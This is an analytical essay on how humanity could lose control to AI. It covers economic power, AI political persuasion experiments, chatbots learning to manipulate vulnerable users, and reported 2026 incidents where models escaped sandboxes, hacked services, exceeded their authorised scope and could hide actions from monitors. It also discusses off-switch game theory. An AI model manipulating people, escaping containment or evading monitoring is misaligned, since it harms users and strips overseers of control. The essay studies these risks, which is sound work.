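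*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their wages and still keep economic power. If AI systems don't earn wages of their own, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Humans would also still buy what the AI economy produces, so their demand would shape its culture.

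This is a strong reply to the claim that all humans would lose power, but a weak one to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose it. The essay predicts that only a small fraction of people would own much capital and that power would become concentrated. According to the World Inequality Report 2022, the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth. If all income came from capital, the poorer half would get about 2% of it, unless governments redistributed it.

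The critic and Kulveit and colleagues therefore disagree about whether a small elite would keep control, but much less about everybody else.

Voters could still order redistribution, since a large majority that cares about something can usually get a law passed. They would be wise to do it while the government still fears a strike, and to ask for shares of their own, which are easier to keep than an income that parliament must approve every year.

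### Aligned advisers might warn people in time

It is hard to see why people would delegate to AI systems to the point of ruin if those systems are honest and do what their users want. The essay questions how the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power when each has a superintelligent adviser to warn them. Its guess is that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to use AI to understand and respond to it.

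Good advisers would have helped the man in Quinn's example, who only needed to see the whole sequence. They would help the hundred business owners less, because an honest adviser could tell each owner that the best move is to hand over the company whatever the others do. The owners need a way to bind one another. The critic's view that a few dozen leaders could do this is plausible, but their bargain would protect them first.

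Ordinary people's AI advisers would also face stronger ones. A tenant whose AI negotiates with a landlord's AI is better off than a tenant without one, but the landlord may be able to pay for a hundred times as much computing power. Having time to respond also helps only while people can still afford to respond. In the grid example, the country had ten years to act, but acting became more expensive each year.

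### Past automation did not disempower people

The mechanization of farming did not make the American public powerless. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now, as machines took over most of the work that people had done for thousands of years. Over the same period, American women won the vote, and black citizens in the South gained it in practice.

The usual answer is that farm workers moved to factories and offices, where employers needed them just as much. Horses and mules had no other work to move to, and their number in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. If AI can do nearly all human jobs, including the new ones it creates, people will likewise have almost no other work to move to.

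But unlike horses, people can own land, vote and organise. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People have often refused technologies or set conditions on them. The expectation of advanced AI might provoke a major conflict even before the technology arrives.

The outcome of such a conflict would depend on when it happened. A general strike would stop 70% of a country's work if AI did the other 30%, but only 1% if AI did 99%.

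## AI persuasion and the preferences people act on

People could keep every vote they have now and still lose control if somebody else determined what they voted for. Suppose 60% of a country's voters oppose a policy. An AI system talks to them about it, support rises from 40% to 55%, and the country votes in favour. The system then obeys the vote and carries out the policy the majority now wants.

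These voters get what they want, but control as Chin and colleagues define it also includes deciding what to want. If the system had argued against the policy, support might have fallen to 25%. If it can move opinion by 15 points in either direction, whoever chooses which side it argues for decides the outcome of every vote in which support starts between 35% and 65%.

### Experiments on political persuasion

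In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group, the average set-up moved people by 9.4 points in a conversation of about nine minutes. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, 36–42% of its original effect remained.

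The models persuaded people mainly by making factual claims. A model told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point. On average, about 16% of the models' claims were inaccurate, and about 30% were in the most persuasive set-ups. But telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims.

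Skilled humans were less persuasive than AI in the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The four experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

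| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, where it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was inaccurate.

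Many participants changed sides, though the 15-point rise on the agreement scale doesn't measure how many. Of those who started out opposed, 48% were in favour after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. In the country with the 60% majority, a system that reached half of the opponents and converted 48% of them would win over 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.48 = 14.4% of all voters. Some of those voters might have changed their minds anyway.

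However, the effects fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed people from the three experiments on attitudes, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI increased donations more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. Four and a half months later, the researchers found no effect on a new donation. Persuasion of this kind may therefore win a vote for a result that people later stop wanting.

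AI models can also change voters' opinions of candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections, and also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) report that about six minutes with a model favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. According to a summary of Lin and colleagues, about a third of the effect lasted more than a month, and the effects were larger than those researchers usually find for political advertising.

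Nature Asia (2025) notes that these participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a warning doesn't make people immune. It is less clear that anyone could get such results outside an experiment, because participants had agreed to take part and few voters would choose to spend 15 minutes debating policy with a chatbot.

### Ordinary conversations with Claude

Most people who use chatbots aren't talking to one that has been told to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examines this more common case. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values.

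Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. About 0.048% of all conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. These rates are low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would have severe potential for false beliefs.

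The figures are rough. The researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not count users who regretted taking Claude's advice and never came back. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Other companies' chatbots may behave differently.

In these cases, unlike in the political experiments, Claude typically confirmed a suspicion the user already had, such as that colleagues were spying on them. A chatbot that does this can make many people's beliefs less accurate without moving the public in any particular direction. That harms those people and may make collective decisions worse, but it doesn't let anyone choose the outcome.

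### Which preferences an AI should serve

An AI system meant to satisfy people can give them what they want or get them to want something easier to provide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. Developers usually train a system to maximise a fixed reward function, R, which scores its actions. The paper replaces R with R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the same action may get a different score afterwards.

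In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist. The first time a system exposes him to conspiracy theories, it scores −100. But this turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans over at least three steps, even if nobody intends it to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same objective.

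A two-step example shows how much depends on which preferences an AI system serves. Suppose a town owns an empty site. This year, the system can either campaign for a data centre or leave the residents alone. Next year, the system will build something on the site, and the residents will score the result out of 20.

| Residents' preferences | Park | Housing | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 4 | 0 |
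| Next year, if rents rise | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Next year, after the AI's campaign | 3 | 3 | 20 |

Without a campaign, there is a 70% chance that rents rise and a 30% chance that residents keep today's preferences. What the system should do depends on which of these preferences count:

- If it obeys residents' earlier preferences, it builds the park, which scores 10 today.
- If it obeys their later preferences, it campaigns for the data centre and then builds it, because it can score 20 that way and at most 10 otherwise.
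- If it obeys the preferences it would expect them to have without its influence, it builds housing. The park has an expected score of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, and housing scores 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2.

Each rule for choosing which preferences an AI system should obey has a drawback. Obeying people's earlier preferences can give them a park when they have come to need homes. Obeying their later preferences rewards the system for manipulating them. Obeying the preferences they would be expected to have without the system's influence ignores any improvement the system brings about, such as residents changing their minds because it told them the soil was poisoned.

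Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of serving people whose preferences change, and find a flaw in each. One definition treats a single set of preferences as the right one, as Yudkowsky's proposal does with extrapolated preferences, but then somebody has to choose that set. Another lets the system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences people might come to have. If residents would always score the empty site at 1, this definition rules out the data centre but doesn't choose between the park and the housing. If they would always score it at 5, none of the three options passes, and the system must leave the site empty unless it draws lots.

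Scores alone also can't show whether the influence was wrong. If an honest course on the town's finances, rather than a campaign, had produced the third row of the table, every number would be the same, but building the data centre might be the right decision.

In "On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues later tested whether training rewards this kind of influence. They trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to manipulate them and behaved normally with the rest.

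The evidence from real users is weaker but supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* reports that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite such disempowering answers. When they used it to select among Claude's answers, the share that were disempowering changed little. Standard training may therefore not create the problem, but it doesn't reliably remove it.

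### Four criteria for legitimate influence

Since the mathematics can't distinguish education from manipulation, we need other criteria. Influence might leave a person in control if that person:

- endorses the new preference on reflection
- would accept how it arose
- could have resisted the influence
- had access to rival sources.

Endorsement resembles an idea of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that people act freely when they want to have the desires that move them. A lack of endorsement explains what went wrong when Claude's users sent messages that didn't feel like their own. But most users who adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept those beliefs, so they would presumably endorse the change. A thorough enough influence also changes the standards people use when they reflect. The residents who wanted the data centre after the campaign might sincerely endorse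 that preference.

A partial solution is to ask whether people would accept how a preference arose. In 1991, John Christman proposed a similar test, which asks whether a person would have resisted the process if they had paid attention to it. A voter might accept that an AI changed her mind with 37 claims, but not if she learned that a third of them were false. Researchers could test this by telling people which claims were false and what instructions the AI had, then counting how many return to their earlier view. The test can be too strict, though. A woman may be embarrassed that she took up opera to impress a boyfriend, but after thirty years her love of opera is surely her own.

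People can often resist AI persuasion. About half of the initial opponents in the 2026 experiments still didn't support the policy after talking to the AI. People also find a model less persuasive if they think it is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, which describes ChatGPT's attempts to correct economic misconceptions.

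However, a group may be unable to resist effectively even if each of its members can. Suppose the country has 10 million voters, so the policy has 6 million opponents, and each independently has a 25% chance of changing sides. The number who do so will almost certainly be within 5,000 of 1.5 million. The system needs to persuade only a little over a million for a majority, so the result is practically certain before the first conversation, even though every opponent could refuse.

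Access to rival sources is easier for a government to check, because it depends on people's surroundings rather than their minds. Argyle says in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic persuasion works as it should only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. But people who have access may not read the other side, and apparent rivals may not be independent. If two campaigns use the same company's model, the company can favour one by deciding which positions the model will argue for. We also don't know how far the effects of opposing AI systems would cancel out, since participants in these experiments talked to one persuader at a time.

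Even if all four criteria are met, the majority may not be in control. Voters in the original example might approve of their new opinion, accept that a conversation changed it, have been free to walk away, and have had newspapers arguing the opposite. But if they would have voted the other way had the system's owner told it to argue the other side, the owner still picked the outcome. The criteria help establish whether a preference belongs to the person who has it. Collective control also requires that the result not depend on which side a single persuader chooses. Otherwise the public relies on his goodwill, which Pettit's conditions rule out.

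### Parents, schools and advertisers

One might object that this standard is impossible to meet, because if shaping people's preferences takes away their control, they have never had any. Parents give their children a language, often a religion and sometimes a political party. Carroll and colleagues mention advertising, political campaigning, therapy, education and government "nudging" as established ways of influencing people.

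The objection is right that no one's preferences are free of influence. Without the AI's campaign, rents, neighbours and newspapers would still have shaped the opinions of the town's residents. So if AI persuasion is a special threat to control, it must be for some reason beyond the fact that it influences people. The reasons usually proposed are its scale, its concentration and the intent behind it.

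AI can persuade on a larger scale than human canvassers can. Holding a 14-minute conversation with each of 10 million voters would take 2.3 million hours, a year's work for almost 1,200 full-time canvassers. At the £140 an hour that canvassers earned in the 2026 experiments, their work would cost about £330 million. An AI system could hold many of these conversations at once. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* adds that language models may remove the burden of profiling people and writing a personal message to each.

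It isn't clear how much personalising a message adds to its persuasiveness. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The larger 2025 experiments also found little benefit from personalisation, but they found that a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message. Scale can't be the whole problem, because schools reach nearly every child for a decade and most people don't think this puts teachers in control of the country.

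A better reply is that AI influence is concentrated, while parents pull in different directions. Suppose each of a thousand equal-sized families shifts its members' support for a policy by 15 points, up or down at random. The average shift will typically be only about half a point. One AI system that talks to all of them can move everybody 15 points the same way. Schools' influence is also fairly concentrated, which is why people fight over the curriculum and want it controlled by officials they can vote out. Voters have no such power over the companies that supply AI models.

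The concentration may not last. In the 2025 experiments, researchers had a small open model generate at least 12 possible replies and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with rich campaigns, but it would also help propagandists.

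A persuader's intent matters less than it first seems. It affects whom we blame, since good parents hope their children will one day be able to disagree with them, whereas an advertiser just wants a sale. But the system that converted Bob didn't need to intend to manipulate him, and a persuader with excellent intentions could still decide how a country votes.

If concentration is the main problem, a country could forbid whoever carries out a policy from campaigning for it. It could also hold a second vote ten months after the first, before the policy takes effect. If the 15-point shift faded as quickly as the AI's effect did in the follow-up survey, only about two points would remain, and 58% of voters would again oppose the policy. But the system might keep talking to voters, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

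## The 2026 training pauses: veto, correction and steering

Even voters who haven't been manipulated need a way to make AI companies act on their decisions. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of its own training over safety worries. The pauses show what it takes to stop an AI company and how little outsiders could have done to force a stop.

### What the companies stopped

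In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then found early signs that Astra, a model it was developing, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller runs and tests continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when it restarted under stricter security, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

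OpenAI itself decided to delay releasing Astra. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would do so.

The second pause began after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI abandoned training that model and paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models.

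OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after it had teams of agents try to break out of its systems and fixed the flaws they found. It told the public three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days, counted from the day of the incident. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

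During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In this case, the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could have forced the decision, because it has the power to halt a release.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's first pauses followed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and a fourth incident during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. OODA Loop reports that Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning has resumed, but some environments stayed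 off until staff could review them or improve the monitoring. Anthropic disclosed this on 31 August. Less than two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's view that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed its own safeguards.

In its latest delay, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January 2027. It wants to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. No incident prompted the delay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The company had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and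 Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

No American regulator had a specific power to halt any of this training. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and OpenAI has asked the state to also require monitoring during training. The EU can restrict or recall a model on the European market, but by then the company has already trained it. A court might have ordered a halt, but someone would first have had to know what to ask the court to stop. The public learned of Anthropic's August pauses only when Anthropic announced them.

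### What each power requires

Veto, correction and steering differ in what their holders need.

| Power | Information | Time | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto: blocking a proposal | What someone plans and what it would probably do | Before the plan takes effect | Others must obey a refusal |
| Correction: undoing a result | What went wrong and why | Before the damage becomes permanent | A way to restore what was lost |
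| Steering: choosing the direction | Which options exist, including ones nobody has proposed | While those options remain open | Others must carry out the choice |

Both companies had a veto over their own plans, but they sometimes lacked the information to use it. Anthropic admits that its models went on to show more severe misalignment than its pre-release checks had led it to expect.

Pausing could also be slow. OpenAI had announced in August that staff should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If that rule covered the September alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

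Correction was only partly possible. OpenAI could repair its own systems and warn more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it couldn't undo a break-in. Correction is hardest for things people can copy. If thousands of people download a model's published weights, nobody can recall every copy.

Outsiders had some of the information needed for correction but lacked the power to carry it out. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Neither organisation could have kept training paused until it had done so.

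Steering requires more of the public than veto or correction does. The public can veto a model by judging that model alone, but steering requires comparing it with alternatives, such as a narrower medical system that no company has offered to build.

### Why a veto may gain its holder nothing

In "Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo" (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed how weak a veto can be. In their model, one side makes a single offer and the other can only accept or refuse. For example, an American school board might put a budget to the voters, knowing that spending will fall to a preset level if they reject it. If that level is too low to run the schools, voters may accept a far bigger budget than they wanted.

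Suppose a number measures how powerful an AI system a country allows. The status quo is 0, the public wants 4 and a company wants 10. Each side prefers results closer to its own ideal. The company makes a proposal, x, and the public can veto it. The public will accept anything at least as close to 4 as the status quo is:

|x − 4| ≤ |0 − 4|, so 0 ≤ x ≤ 8

The company therefore proposes 8, and the public accepts. (If the public would refuse when indifferent, the company can propose slightly less.) The outcome is 4 away from what the public wants, just as the starting point was, so the public is no better off than before. Its veto did prevent 10, which would have been worse.

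If the two sides swapped roles, the public would propose 4. The company would accept, because 4 is closer to 10 than 0 is. The right to write the proposal is therefore worth a lot more to the public than the right to refuse it.

A bad status quo makes the veto even weaker. If a rival country's progress makes doing nothing harmful, leaving the public at −2, the public will accept anything up to 10 and the company gets all it wants. Companies therefore gain by persuading people that inaction is dangerous, whether or not it is.

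The public also can't use its veto to reverse an earlier decision. Once it accepts 8, that becomes the status quo, and only the company can propose going back to 4.

This model may not fit AI well, for two reasons. First, the company's offer may not be final. If the company must make another offer after a refusal, and delay hurts it more than it hurts the public, the public can hold out for something closer to 4. AI companies do think delay hurts them. Freedom Bunker quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

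The other is that the public may not know what it is accepting. If the company promises 8 and delivers 12, the public ends up twice as far from its ideal as it was at the start.

### The off-switch game

A veto over an AI system that is already running works only if the system lets people use it. In "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell asked when a robot would have a reason to let people switch it off.

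The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Let U be the value of the action to the human, with being switched off worth 0. The robot's goal is to make the human's outcome as good as possible, but it doesn't know U. The human does, and lets the robot act only if U is positive. The robot's three options are therefore worth:

- acting at once: E[U], the average value of U given what the robot believes
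- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)], because the human blocks the action whenever U is negative

Waiting is never worse than the other two, and it is better than both if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, while waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. But if the robot is certain the action is good, acting and waiting are both worth 10, and even a small loss from delay would be a reason to ignore the human.

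The result also depends on the human choosing well. If she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε, which beats acting at once only if ε is below 40%. If the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, ε must be below 10%. In this example, the robot should defer only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted at once. The same problem arose with the loan reviewer, who began to do harm once the scores improved.

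The human needs enough information too. Andrew Garber and colleagues (2024) studied a version in which the robot and the human each see only part of the situation. They found that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown, because it may know something she doesn't.

The most doubtful assumption is that the robot has the same goal as the human. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said its reward signal already correctly penalised what the agent did in September. The agent did it anyway, so rewarding the right behaviour doesn't guarantee that a system has the right aim. Ryan Carey showed in "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (2018) that a robot with mistaken beliefs about what humans value may also ignore a command to shut down.

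The game has only one human. If a robot serves three groups whose majority preferences form a cycle, there may be no single U for it to learn, and the groups may disagree about when to press the switch.

### Who would hold humanity's veto

George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy becomes harder to change as more people have to agree. Suppose AI is advancing at a speed of 8, and three states want speeds of 2, 4 and 9. If each has a veto, the speed stays at 8, because the third state blocks any slowdown and the other two block any acceleration. If a majority decides, the first two can lower it to 4.

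Who benefits from a deadlock depends on what happens without an agreement. If companies may train models until states agree to stop them, a single state's veto protects the companies. The consensus rule in the talks on autonomous weapons has this effect. If companies need every state's consent, a single veto stops them everywhere. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99% chance of consenting to a model, the chance of unanimous consent would be 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. Requiring unanimity would therefore block many dangerous models, but also many that almost everyone wanted.

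A majority veto makes deadlock much less likely, but may not produce a stable policy. If the assembly with cyclic preferences had paused AI, a majority would block a proposal to regulate it but allow a proposal to race. Later majorities would allow regulation and then another pause, so policy could keep cycling through the three options.

In 2026, companies held the only veto that stopped any training. A company can stop its own work but not its rivals', and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A company that wants its rivals to stop too needs their agreement, so each rival has a veto over the pause. If five companies decide independently and each is 80% likely to agree, the chance that all five agree is only about a third.

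*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might also prevent willing companies from coordinating a pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the industry's pace. A government could provide one by ordering all the companies to stop, but then the government would hold the veto.

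### From stopping AI to pacing it

The pauses interrupted particular projects at particular companies. The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" raised the broader question of how fast the most advanced AI should progress. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adopted the phrase for a plan in three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
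2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step. Amodei says that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe, with outsiders confirming that companies have done so, and doesn't mean halting training. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. By September 2026 he believed that one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk and would also give society time to deliberate.

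*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks and admit outside testers and evaluators. Under the version Mynavi News describes, officials could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work.

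Such a waiting period limits how fast AI can speed up its own development. A company that has to wait 90 days after each new model before using it to build the next can complete only about four rounds a year, however quickly AI does the research. With a 14-day wait, the maximum is 26. Neither rule limits how much more capable each model may be than the last, and models that have finished their waiting period can still be used for research.

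In these proposals, the power to block a model is a veto, and the evaluators would supply the information needed to use it. The power to set the waiting period is closer to steering, because officials could choose a speed without a company proposing one first. But they would steer only the speed, and companies would still decide which kinds of AI to build, subject to the safety rules.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. The agenda-setter model gives this objection some force, because if Congress only accepted or rejected Amodei's draft, he would be the proposer and the public's representatives would have only a veto. But Congress can amend a bill, and Amodei's preference for a law over self-regulation gives it the chance to do so.

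Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects to the regulator instead. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials with power over it, and that regulating big companies could let them write the rules and shut out competitors. A bad regulator could affect every company at once. But the alternative in 2026 was for each company to judge itself, and voters have more influence over officials than over Anthropic's founders.

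Others think the proposals are too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that companies could game the risk reports, audits need some way to force a change, and evaluators haven't received all the access the companies promised. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's September essay but expected companies to continue research while withholding new capabilities from release. This would delay public access to new capabilities without slowing the automation of research inside the companies.

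Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a law against AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a law would permanently veto one kind of AI, and legislators would have to define "too powerful to control." Amodei rejects even a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi asks whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. His answer would show whether he objects to pausing itself or only to pausing without other countries.

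The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most to such a pause, have shown little interest. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal because "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given the newspaper some reason to think so. He also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, insists that no slowdown may let China overtake the United States and its allies. If China agreed, it would therefore be accepting a pace meant to keep it behind.

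## A formal measure of human power

To say that a slower pace would leave people with more control over AI is to compare amounts of control, which requires a way to measure it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) offers one and proposes that AI systems should promote human power as their main objective. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, which is close to how Chin and colleagues define control.

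### Counting outcomes

The proposal develops earlier work on empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, suggested in 2005 as a universal measure of an agent's control. It treats someone's actions as a channel for sending information into the future, and asks how much the channel can carry:

E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action and S is the situation that results. The mutual information, I(A; S), is how many bits an observer of S would learn about A on average, and "max" means that the person varies her actions in whatever way makes I(A; S) largest. If every action has one certain result, E is the logarithm of the number of different results, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains. A person who can bring about 8 outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one more bit. Chance lowers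 E. Two levers that do different things give one bit if they always work, but only about half a bit if each produces the other's result 11% of the time.

The agent must also be able to perceive the results. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) therefore describe empowerment as measuring both control and the ability to sense it.

This definition doesn't include goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer to give someone broad influence over things that serve none of her goals, even when it could have let her achieve all her goals. A hospital robot might give a patient 1,000 settings for the lights in an empty warehouse instead of a bell that calls the nurse, because the lights provide about ten bits of empowerment and the bell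 provides one.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people achieve what they were trying to achieve. If every button in a lift leads to the wrong floor, but no two lead to the same floor, the lift provides as much empowerment as one that works.

### Goals, mistakes and risk

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by the goals she could achieve:

W_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g V_h(s, g)^ζ

- h is a person and s is the present state of the world.
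- g is a goal she might have, which means reaching any one of a set of states. The sum Σ runs over all her possible goals.
- V_h(s, g) is the AI's estimate of the probability that she would achieve g if she pursued it.
- ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that makes reliable results count for more. Heitzig and Potham use 2.
- W_h(s) is her power in bits.

The sum inside the logarithm, X_h, is roughly the number of goals she can reach. If she can choose freely among 8 goals and is sure to succeed, X_h = 8 and she again has 3 bits.

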